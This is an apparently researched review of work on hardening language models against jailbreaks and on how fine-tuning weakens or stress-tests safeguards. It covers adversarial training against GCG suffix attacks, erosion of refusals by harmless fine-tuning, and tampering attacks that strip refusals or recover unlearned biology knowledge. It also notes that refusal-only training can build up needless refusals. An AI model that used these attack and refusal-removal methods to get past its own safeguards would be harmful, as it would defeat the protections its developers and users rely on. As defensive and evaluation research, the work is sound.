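Even with PGD, the search takes up most of the computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight inner steps account for about two-thirds of a LAT update. They made both loops more efficient and tested the result on classifiers that sort text into two categories. They did not test chat models, so their results are not evidence about refusals or jailbreaks.

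The inner search uses PGD to find a perturbation on a surrogate, a copy of the model with 25% of its feed-forward neurons removed. The outer update applies that perturbation to the full model. It keeps the classifier frozen and trains a ReFT module at one layer, which edits hidden states instead of weights.

The choice of which neurons to remove matters. He and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then adding up the sizes of these products over a small set of texts. A neuron scores highly if it is active and the loss is sensitive to it. GCG succeeded 26% of the time on the unpruned Pythia-1.4B, 33% after they removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the neurons, and 95% after they removed a random quarter. With half the neurons removed, the rate was 89%. If a surrogate differs too much from the full model, its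 perturbations don't make the full model fail, so the full model learns little from training on them.

The main tests used classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 97% to 99% of the time. Random suffixes, with up to 500 tries per review, succeeded 73% to 98% of the time.

| Model | Method | Parameters trained | Trillion operations per step | GCG | Random suffixes |
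|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAT, full fine-tuning | 100% | 167.0 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAT, LoRA | 0.56% | 184.5 | 8% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ReFT and surrogate | 0.0066% | 139.8 | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LAT, full fine-tuning | 100% | 66.4 | 10% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | CAT, LoRA | 0.96% | 75.9 | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | ReFT and surrogate | 0.0085% | 39.2 | 26% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B | LAT, full fine-tuning | 100% | 28.6 | 14% | 1% |
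| Pythia-1.4B | CAT, LoRA | 0.95% | 32.2 | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | ReFT and surrogate | 0.0203% | 19.6 | 33% | 14% |

On average, the new method used 29.6% fewer operations than LAT and trained 0.0118% of the parameters. The LoRA runs needed more operations than full fine-tuning because they used ten inner steps instead of eight and had to send the error signal all the way down to the embeddings.

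He and colleagues call the loss of robustness moderate. That seems fair for Llama, but random suffixes succeeded six times as often against Qwen after the new method as after LAT. On two other tasks, both with Pythia, the new method did at least as well as LAT. GCG attacks on a spam filter succeeded 8% of the time after the new method and 29% after LAT. In a password-checking task, GCG's success rate fell to 52% with the new method, 88% with LAT, and 4% with R2D2, which trains on real token attacks.

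The savings in operations ranged from 16% for Llama to 41% for Qwen. By the paper's formulas, about 13 trillion of the 27 trillion operations saved for Qwen come from the outer update, 7 trillion from pruning, and 7 trillion from perturbing layer 18 instead of layer 8, which shortens the backward pass. LAT with full fine-tuning could also perturb a higher layer, though the model might be less robust. For Llama, the formulas give the published count of 139.8 trillion operations only if the surrogate is not pruned. With 25% pruning they give about 118 trillion, so the paper may understate Llama's saving.

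On H200 GPUs, the new method cut the time per step by 31.8% for Pythia but only 12.7% for Qwen. Peak memory fell from 25.4 to 11.0 GB for Pythia and from 56.4 to 14.8 GB for Qwen. If gradients and Adam averages are stored as 16-bit numbers, dropping most of them would save about 18 GB for Qwen. Much of the remaining 23 GB saved probably came from storing fewer activations, since the perturbation and the ReFT module were both at layer 18 of 36 and the backward pass could stop there. The CAT run on Qwen still needed 51.2 GB.

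### The adapter has to cover the attacked tokens

ReFT often edits only a few tokens, sometimes just the last one, which a classifier uses for its decision. A suffix attack changes several tokens. He and colleagues found that protecting only the last token is not enough, because attention in the next layer copies information from the unprotected tokens into the last one.

Suppose the last token gives 10% of its attention to each of five attacked tokens before it, and the attack has shifted each one's value by 1 in the same direction. Even if ReFT restores the last token perfectly, the next layer's attention output for it shifts by 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, as long as the attention weights stay the same. The paper proves a general version, with correction terms for changes in the attention weights and for imperfect repair of the last token.

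The remedy is to train one shared edit for a window of tokens at the end of the text. On Pythia, widening the window from one token to 20 lowered GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on unattacked reviews. The module also worked much better in early or middle layers than in late ones, probably because the attack has spread through more of the hidden state by the late layers.

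This remedy is harder to apply to chat models, because an attacker can put instructions anywhere in a long document and the model writes many tokens after reading it. When He and colleagues moved the attack on the Pythia classifier from the end of the review to a point 90% of the way through, the 20-token window still lowered GCG's success rate from 58% to 34%, but this was a smaller drop than the one from 97% to 26% for suffixes.

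### Training on short attacks

Teams that want to train on real token attacks can save time by keeping the suffixes short. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that the suffix length needed in training grows only with the square root of the suffix length the model must resist. If so, resisting suffixes four times as long would require training on suffixes twice as long.

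Their proof concerns a single-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its input. An attacker perturbs the last M examples. Under certain assumptions, the error under attack is at most of the order

d + d²/N + N²·M_test²/M_train⁴

where d is the number of features per example and N is the number of unperturbed examples. The last term stays constant if M_train grows in proportion to the square root of M_test. This is an upper limit for a very simple model, and it does not specify how many tokens a real model needs.

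Fu and colleagues tested the idea on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using LoRA on the query and key matrices of the attention blocks. They trained with GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30%, even when the attacks used 120-token suffixes. When training and testing both used GCG, the success rate correlated strongly (above 0.7) with √M_test/M_train for every model. With other attacks, the correlation was often weak or absent, in some cases because training had already reduced the success rate to almost zero.

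These correlations support the general claim that training on short attacks helps defend against long ones, but they don't establish that the relationship involves a square root. The plain ratio M_test/M_train also rises with longer test attacks and falls with longer training attacks, so it would probably correlate with attack success too.

Training Llama-3-8B took 20.2 hours with 50-token suffixes, 13.1 hours with 20 tokens and 9.7 hours with five. Extrapolating to zero tokens gives about 8.5 hours, so most of the 13.1 hours at 20 tokens does not depend on the suffix length.

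The paper also mentions lower GPU memory use as an advantage. If a request and its target answer total 100 tokens, shortening the suffix from 50 to 20 tokens cuts the sequence length from 150 to 120 tokens and activation memory by about a fifth. Peak memory would fall by less if the ordinary conversations in the training data are longer than the attacked requests.

### Can a small adapter resist many kinds of attack?

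A low-rank adapter might learn to refuse plain requests but lack the capacity to resist a wide range of attacks. He et al. tested this by varying the rank of the ReFT module on the Llama film-review classifier.

| Rank | Parameters trained | Accuracy without attack | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0004% | 98% | 94% |
| 16 | 0.0017% | 97% | 87% |
| 32 | 0.0033% | 98% | 56% |
| 64 | 0.0066% | 98% | 15% |

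At rank 4, the classifier was almost as vulnerable as it was without any defence, yet its ordinary accuracy was as good as at rank 64. Someone choosing the rank by ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem. Robustness was still improving quickly at the highest rank tested.

The numbers can't be carried over to LoRA. The ReFT module has to repair the hidden state at one layer, while LoRA usually changes many matrices throughout the model, so even a low-rank adapter can act at many points. The comparison also covers only one model, one task and one attack.

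The chat-model results show that LoRA can support considerable robustness. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, to zero on both models tested, from 76% on Vicuna-7B and 89% on Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-7B fell less, from 84% to 42% with 20-token suffixes and to 55% with 50-token ones. The adapter may have been too limited to learn a broader defence, or suffixes may have been the wrong attacks to learn it from. Training on the same suffixes at several LoRA ranks, and then on a wider mix of attacks at a fixed rank, would help to separate the two explanations.

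Raising the rank requires few extra resources compared with the search. On the example model, going from rank 16 to rank 64 adds about 2 GB of memory for the adapter and its optimiser state, and hardly any computation.

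## What happens to a model over many rounds of fine-tuning?

When a team fine-tunes the same model repeatedly, losses of ability too small to notice in one round can add up. If each round removed 1% of a model's remaining ability at some task, about 60% of the original ability would be left after 50 rounds.

How much the effects of fine-tuning build up over many rounds depends partly on how the team organises the rounds. Most evidence on long sequences of rounds comes from ordinary tasks, although several studies have measured how a single round of ordinary fine-tuning affects a model's refusals.

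### Restarting, stacking or merging

A team that uses LoRA can start each round from the frozen original model and train a new adapter on the examples from all rounds so far. It can also stack adapters by freezing the earlier ones and training a new one on top. Or it can merge each adapter into the weights and train the next one on the merged model.

| | Restart | Stack | Merge and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
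| Undoing the latest round | Exact: load the previous adapter | Exact: remove the newest adapter | Exact only from saved files |
| Undoing one earlier round | Retrain without its examples | Possible, but later adapters learned with it in place | Retrain all later rounds |
| Earlier fixes | Kept if their examples stay in the training data | Still on file, but later adapters can counteract them | Later rounds can overwrite them |
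| Storage after 50 rounds | 20 GB, plus all the examples | 20 GB | 816 GB as full copies, or 20 GB as the original and all adapters |

A 16-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter example model takes 16 GB, so saving a full copy after each of 50 rounds takes 800 GB. An adapter with 40 million parameters takes 80 MB, so saving 50 of them takes 4 GB. Storing the original model adds 16 GB in either case.

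A team that merges adapters into the model doesn't have to save a full copy of each version. If it keeps the original weights and every adapter, it can rebuild any version exactly by repeating the merges in the same order, provided the software does the arithmetic the same way each time. Subtracting the newest adapter from the merged weights is a less reliable way to recover the previous version, because merging rounds the weights.

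Restarting takes more computation. If every round adds the same number of examples and the team trains on all the examples so far each time, 50 rounds take 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units of training instead of 50. Keeping only a sample of the older examples reduces the computation but could weaken the older fixes.

With stacking, the deployed model has to run all the adapters. Fifty adapters have 2 billion parameters in total, which adds about a quarter to the computation for each token unless the team merges them into a copy of the model for deployment.

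A team could also train each adapter separately on the original model and add them together afterwards, but the combined change may be too large. Suppose two adapters for similar attacks each raise the model's tendency to refuse by 3 points, which is enough to stop the attack each was trained on. Together they raise it by about 6, and the model may then refuse some harmless requests. A second adapter trained on top of the first would learn only the increase that was still needed.

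Apart from rounding, stacking and merging give the same model:

W₀ + (α/r)·(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₅₀A₅₀)

Stacking therefore makes it easier to go back, but it doesn't stop changes from building up while all the adapters are in use.

### Small files, large changes

A small adapter can still change a model a lot. Rank limits how many directions a matrix can change in, but not how strongly it can change. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains only 8,192 numbers, yet their product can alter all 16.8 million entries, with no limit on the size of the change. If a single direction in the activations largely controls refusals, as earlier studies found, one strong change may be enough to remove them.

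*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The LoRA adapters had 16.8 million parameters, about 0.25% of the model. Training raised the share of harmful answers to a set of harmful requests from zero to 31.7%.

### New dominant directions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) uses singular value decomposition to find the ten strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix and compares them with all the directions of the original. It calls a strong direction an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold. This is possible because a direction can be a blend of many original ones. In 4,096 dimensions, an even blend of all the original directions has a similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, to each of them.

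LoRA created intruder dimensions in RoBERTa-base and, at ranks up to 256, in Llama-2-7B. Full fine-tuning created almost none, as did LoRA at rank 2,048 when trained on mathematics problems.

To find out whether these directions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

W′ = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)·σ·u·vᵀ

ΔW is the change made by fine-tuning, u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, and σ is its strength. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. With rank-256 adapters trained on mathematics, a λ of 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting in Llama-2-7B and lowered mathematics accuracy by only 0.1%. With rank-16 adapters, it undid 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%, so performance on the new task sometimes depends on the intruders. Weakening original directions of similar strength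 made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that the intruders caused the forgetting.

After a single task, LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, even when both had learned the task equally well. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in turn, however, performance on earlier tasks fell much faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, at every rank from 1 to 64. In the LoRA runs, they merged the adapter after each task and started a new one, and each task added its own intruder dimensions.

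The lowest ranks did worst, but their higher learning rates may partly explain this. The recipe raised α with rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the learning rate was 0.0012 at rank 1 and about 0.00002 at rank 64, compared with 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. The result at rank 64 is harder to explain this way because its learning rate was less than twice that of full fine-tuning.

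The current version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025, advises developers to keep separate adapters for separate tasks and not combine them. That works for a model with distinct jobs, but it is harder to do with safety fixes because requests aren't labeled with the fix they need. Restarting from the original model also prevents intruders from accumulating, and it puts all the fixes into one adapter.

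### How strong a change has to be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when an intruder dimension should appear:

s* = θ / (γ·σ₁)

Here θ is a critical strength calculated from the original matrix alone, σ₁ is the largest singular value of the adapter's product BA, and γ is the scaling factor α/r. The result s* is the factor by which a developer can scale the adapter before an intruder appears. If θ is 6 and γσ₁ is 4, s* is 1.5.

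This suggests how damage might build up over several rounds, although the paper tested the formula on single adapters. A second round of equal strength would bring the total to 8 and cross the threshold if it were in the same direction as the first, but would leave both at 4, below the threshold, if the directions were unrelated. Repeated training against similar attacks may therefore be more likely to harm the model's other abilities than the same number of unrelated rounds.

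Across 9,840 matrix scans with adapters trained on ordinary tasks, the formula's prediction was within a factor of two 82% of the time. Using each adapter's median threshold as a constant prediction worked just as well, but finding that median requires the scans that the formula is meant to replace. The formula also predicted fairly well which matrices would contain intruders, though the intruders tended to appear somewhat earlier than predicted.

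The same default recipe affected some models far more than others. With rank-256 adapters, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B had intruder dimensions, compared with 8–17% in the Qwen and Llama models and none in OLMo-2. Halving Mistral's learning rate lowered this to 27%. It also reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text), from 4.71 to 1.12. The model did at least as well on mathematics. Halving the rate for Qwen made little difference because Qwen had forgotten little at the full rate.

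Full fine-tuning created hardly any intruders because it spread its changes over about 345 to 385 directions. Xie and Alanwar found that the strongest of these directions stayed 100 to 200 times below the threshold.

A learning rate that is safe for one round may be too high for many. *GAIN* (2026) reports training with LoRA on eight kinds of text in turn. At a learning rate that caused almost no forgetting after one kind, average forgetting reached 10.2% after all eight. At a higher rate, Mistral-7B's perplexity on the first kind of text first fell to 31% below the original model's, then rose to 44% above it. *GAIN* attributes the forgetting to LoRA's structure and proposes a rival method. Xie and Alanwar object that this explanation cannot account for the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

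Another sequential study found the opposite of Shuttleworth and colleagues' result. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT-base on four language tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA.

But LoRA had much less to forget. Average accuracy just after each task was about 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA (estimated by adding the forgotten points back to the final averages of 64.5% and 59.5%). Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002. LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, so the LoRA runs were probably undertrained. Pandey's result is therefore weak evidence that LoRA can be trained successfully over many rounds without forgetting.

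### Repeated safety rounds

Alternating between attacking a model and repairing it is an established practice. In multi-round automatic red-teaming (MART), a 2023 method, one model writes attacks while another trains on safe responses to them. Rapid response, proposed in 2024, aims to block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. It can do this by retraining a separate filter that screens requests, which leaves the chat model's weights unchanged.

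Mou and colleagues tested LoRA over three safety rounds. They split 15 types of jailbreak into three groups, added one group per round, and trained a new adapter on refusals each time. For comparison, they used full fine-tuning with DPO instead of refusal training. The table shows the results for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, with jailbreak success measured on attacks not used in training.

| After round | LoRA: jailbreak success | LoRA: MMLU | LoRA: MT-Bench | DPO: jailbreak success | DPO: MMLU | DPO: MT-Bench |
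|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 7.43 | 18.3% | 54.5% | 7.43 |
| 1 | 10.8% | 54.1% | 7.39 | 12.3% | 53.3% | 7.40 |
| 2 | 5.8% | 53.5% | 7.22 | 10.7% | 52.9% | 7.48 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 53.7% | 7.16 | 8.7% | 44.7% | 7.28 |

Each LoRA round made the model safer and had little effect on exam knowledge, but slightly lowered the conversation score. Three rounds are too few to predict what 50 would do. In the DPO runs, MMLU scores changed little in the first two rounds and then fell eight points in the third, so good early results don't guarantee good results later.

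The two runs differed in training objective as well as fine-tuning method, so the experiment doesn't show that LoRA handles repeated rounds better than full fine-tuning. In the same group's single-round tests, DPO was weaker than refusal training even when both used LoRA.

Those single-round tests, in which LoRA learned refusals from the same collection of jailbreaks all at once, are a more useful comparison. Jailbreak success fell to 0.45% for Llama, compared with 1.5% after three rounds, and to 7.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 14.6%. Llama's conversation score also stayed higher, at 7.31. These results support restarting with pooled examples, although the number of training steps may also have differed.

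The published scores combine all attacks, so progress on some could hide whether the third round weakened the model against the first group of jailbreaks. The scores also don't count how many harmless requests the model refused. These refusals could easily build up when every round contains only refusals, since nothing in the data penalises excessive refusal. A team could check for both problems by keeping the test attacks from every round, adding a fixed set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and rerunning all of them after each round.

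Mou and colleagues also point out that their attacks were fixed in advance. Real attackers would adapt to each new version of the model.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Between safety rounds, a model may be trained to summarise documents or answer customers' questions. Such training can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless, as the Alpaca result shows. Reasoning training also made s1.1-32B give harmful answers far more often.

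Li and colleagues argue that harmless requests partly activate the same weights as harmful ones. Suppose a matrix receives the input h = (1, 0.1), where the first number reflects an everyday topic and the second also helps the model recognise danger. The gradient is the error signal multiplied by h, so each update also changes the response to the second number, at a tenth of the rate for the first. A harmful request with the input (0, 1) will then get a different response, even though the training data contained no similar requests.

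Researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to recognise harmful requests paired with safe responses. After LoRA training on Alpaca, the classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. This means the model's activations had moved, but a classifier trained on the new activations might still find the same information in them.

Models sometimes retain the information they need to refuse, even after fine-tuning makes them comply. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that, after reasoning training on harmless data, models often still identify requests they should refuse but then produce reasons to help anyway. This explains only some of the failures. The paper also reports that very little safety data can restore the refusals, which suggests that training had not erased everything they depended on.

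*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as one of continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. A standard remedy is to mix old examples into the new data. Another, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Pandey tested this second method with full fine-tuning on the four language tasks, and the best setting still had 15.5% forgetting. The method also stores an old value and an importance score for each weight, which would take 32 GB for the example model in 16-bit numbers.

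### Constraining the update

SaLoRA, the method that Li and colleagues propose, prevents the adapter from writing to directions that matter for refusals. Before training, the software runs about 300 harmful requests with safe responses through the model. For each adapted matrix, it finds the 32 strongest directions in the output and stores them as the columns of a matrix U. The adapter's contribution then becomes

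C·B·A, where C = I − U·Uᵀ

Multiplying the adapter's output by C removes the part that lies along the protected directions. If the only protected direction were (1, 0), an output of (0.3, 0.5) would become (0, 0.5). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, protecting 32 leaves more than 99% of them available for the new task.

Safe LoRA instead projects the finished adapter onto the directions in which the chat model's weights differ from those of its base model, the version before chat and safety training. This keeps changes within directions that earlier safety training used, whereas SaLoRA keeps changes out of directions that harmful requests activate. The table shows the share of harmful answers after rank-16 training on Alpaca.

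| Model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA did best on all four models, but the test favored it because its protected directions came from 70% of a collection of harmful requests and the test used the other 30%. In a separate test, Llama-3.1 trained with SaLoRA resisted jailbreak suffixes about as well as the original model, which is some reassurance.

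Safe LoRA did much better in Le's experiment, where it removed almost all harmful answers. Li and colleagues call the method unstable because its results depend on its settings. Safe LoRA also requires access to the base model.

Mistral was safer after fine-tuning with SaLoRA than before, so the method did more than preserve the model's existing safety. Li and colleagues suggest that training weakened other features and left the safety features relatively stronger. The model may also have refused more requests of every kind.

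SaLoRA needs little extra computation. Preparation took about seven minutes, and training took 2.98 hours, compared with 2.95 hours for LoRA. On eight commonsense tests, a rank-16 model averaged 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. SaLoRA's saved file is twice as large as LoRA's because the adapter doesn't start at zero and the software needs both its starting and final values. Saving the files from fifty rounds on the example model would take 8 GB instead of 4 GB.

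SaLoRA's constraint is meant for ordinary fine-tuning. A round meant to improve refusals may need to change the directions that the constraint protects, so a team would probably turn it off for safety rounds and recalculate the protected directions afterwards.

### Changing the training settings

Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the harm comes from poor training settings and can be avoided without special protection. They fine-tuned Llama models on harmless datasets, including Alpaca. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful.

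The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the weights can move. With Adam, one step usually moves a weight by no more than roughly the learning rate, so the total movement is limited to approximately the learning rate times the number of steps.

Kwak and colleagues also propose keeping an exponential moving average of the weights during training:

average ← μ·average + (1 − μ)·current weights

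When μ is close to 1, a brief change in the current weights barely affects the average, which stays closer to the original model. Keeping the average requires storing a second copy of the weights being trained. For the example model, that copy takes 80 MB for an adapter in 16-bit numbers but 16 GB for full fine-tuning.

The safety figures come from keyword matching for typical refusal phrases. This method can count a harmless but unusual answer as unsafe, or miss an unsafe one that apologises and then helps. The drop from 16% to 5% is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are uncertain.

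### Do these explanations conflict?

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals both because it changes safety-related directions and because its training settings are poor. The loss of refusals depends roughly on how far the weights move and how much each unit of movement affects refusals. Suppose a model refuses a request with a margin of 2 points, and ordinary training lowers the margin by 0.5 points per unit of distance. After five units, the model no longer refuses. Better settings might reach the same task accuracy after three units, leaving a margin of 0.5 points. SaLoRA would still allow the weights to move five units but would reduce the margin lost per unit.

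The intruder results fit this account too. LoRA concentrates its changes in a few directions, which makes a threshold easier to cross, and the learning rate helps determine whether they cross it. Xie and Alanwar removed most of the supposedly structural problem in Mistral by halving the learning rate. But neither they nor Shuttleworth and colleagues measured refusals, so intruder dimensions are only a possible cause of lost safety training.

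The stronger versions of these claims do conflict. *GAIN* holds that LoRA's forgetting over a sequence is not due to the learning rate, while Kwak and colleagues hold that developers can largely avoid safety problems by choosing better settings. If Kwak and colleagues are right, plain LoRA with good settings should be about as safe as SaLoRA at the same task accuracy. Li and colleagues' comparison can't show whether this is true, because the Alpaca runs all used a learning rate of 0.0002.

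Unequal tuning is a common weakness of such comparisons. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that plain LoRA performed about as well as its more advanced variants. Only one of the studies it surveyed tuned both learning rate and batch size and compared methods at several ranks. The paper's results concern ordinary performance, so SaLoRA's safety advantage might remain after better tuning even if its lead on commonsense tests disappeared.

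Better settings may also help less over many rounds than in one. If a team cuts the distance per round to a fifth, 50 rounds still add up to ten times the original single-round distance if they all move in the same direction, or about 1.4 times if their directions are unrelated, because unrelated movements partly cancel. Real sequences probably fall in between. Restarting from the original model each time avoids this accumulation, so for a small safety team with a modest number of examples, the additional training is probably worthwhile.

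## What can low-cost fine-tuning tell evaluators about a model's safeguards?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Evaluators also weaken refusals deliberately to learn how robust they are before an attacker does. Adapter training is inexpensive and can either strengthen or weaken safeguards, so it makes these tests affordable but also helps attackers.

### Why evaluators test more than prompts

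A prompt test measures how the released model responds, but anyone who downloads the weights can change them and switch off any filters that came with the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that a risk assessment of an open-weight model should cover the changes an attacker could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

The same applies to closed models whose providers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper, cites a 2024 study that removed safeguards from both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2. But providers can screen customers' training data, so an evaluator should test the service with its screening on.

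Results for gpt-oss-120b show how much a prompt test can miss. On a set of free-response questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, not because it lacked knowledge. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline.

Few developers have published such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers had rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed, and Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose pre-release fine-tuning tests had been published. But expectations are rising. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before release. One of the two organisations behind the framework,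 Z.AI, develops open-weight models.

### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

In a 2025 study, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could remove the refusals of gpt-oss-120b and how dangerous the model could then become. This high-cost test assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

Refusals fell to almost zero with little loss of general ability. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on every internal test except one, where it was a point ahead. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3. The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general problems such as poor time management. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned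 model had not reached the company's "High" risk threshold in either field, and OpenAI released the original model.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the comparison, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This made gpt-oss look like a bigger step forward than it was. OpenAI could also have underestimated the worst case because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and it did not try adding back the hazardous texts it had filtered out of the original training data. Such an estimate also becomes outdated as attackers' tools and training methods improve, even though the downloaded weights stay the same.

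### Fine-tuning as a stress test

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompt attacks with tampering, which means changing a model's weights or activations. They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They used five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on each version.

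The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
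| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

In tests that used only prompts, representation rerouting appeared to have removed nearly all the knowledge. But 16 or fewer training steps undid the best unlearning methods. That is too little training to teach a model much biology from scratch, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. TAR resisted the training better, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

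Fine-tuning tests can also help evaluators of closed models, who can't foresee every prompt attack. Che and colleagues ran both an adapter test and a full fine-tuning test, and the more successful of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did the same on 60 models against attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might achieve. This evidence is limited because all 65 models came from the same original model, and most were successive checkpoints from eight training methods.

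### A failed test proves more than a passed one

A safeguard that fails a low-cost fine-tuning test is weak, because anyone with the same method and budget could break it. If it passes, evaluators know only that it withstood the attempts they made.

*TamperBench* shows how a weak fine-tuning attack can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. It scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that are more compliant, specific and convincing. After a deliberately weak attack, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 without Booster, a training method meant to make safeguards last, and 0.07 with it. After a full-strength attack, the model trained with Booster scored at least 0.82.

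Passing a test is stronger evidence that a safeguard is robust when the evaluator has made more attempts to break it. Suppose 5% of the possible settings for one fine-tuning method would break a safeguard, and an evaluator picks settings at random. Ten attempts would miss the weakness 60% of the time, 40 attempts 13% of the time, and 100 attempts less than 1% of the time. But repeating one method will never find a weakness that only another method can exploit.

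A model that fails a safety test after an attack isn't necessarily dangerous, because the attack may also have ruined the model. When *TamperBench* maximised harmful answers without other limits, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The main results therefore exclude attacks that lowered this accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. Even so, at least one attack on each of the 21 models, including five with special defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

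The significance of passing a fine-tuning test also depends on who might attack the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who don't change weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams capable of full fine-tuning, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. An adapter test roughly represents an attack by a skilled developer. Even if a model passes, a professional team could break its safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download, so a pass doesn't mean that only experts will have an unsafe version.

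### When an adapter test is too mild

Adapters seem to be a good substitute for full fine-tuning when removing refusals. Across the models in *TamperBench*, harmful fine-tuning produced an average score of 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning. Averages can hide differences between models, though, and Che and colleagues found that the two methods did not always do equally well.

An adapter test is most likely to understate the risk when the attacker wants to teach a model new skills. Low-rank adapters learned less than full fine-tuning in Biderman and colleagues' programming experiments, so an adapter might remove a model's refusals without showing how capable full fine-tuning could make it. The test can also understate the risk if the adapter covers only some layers, if the evaluator chooses a poor learning rate, or if compressing the model to 4 bits reduces its ability.

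Evaluators can reasonably start with adapter fine-tuning. If the safeguard fails, they would learn little more about it from a full fine-tuning run. If it holds, they can spend the remaining budget on full fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering.

### What lower cost allows

Because adapters save more memory than computation, their main benefit is that more people can run the tests, on hardware they already have.

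Developers tend to report better results for their own defences than outsiders find. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but the best defence in tests by other teams had lasted only several hundred.

Cheaper runs also let evaluators repeat a test with different random seeds. This is especially important after a search over many settings, because the highest score is partly luck. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 40 equally effective settings will score about 0.06 too high on average. Repeating the winning setting with new seeds corrects for this.

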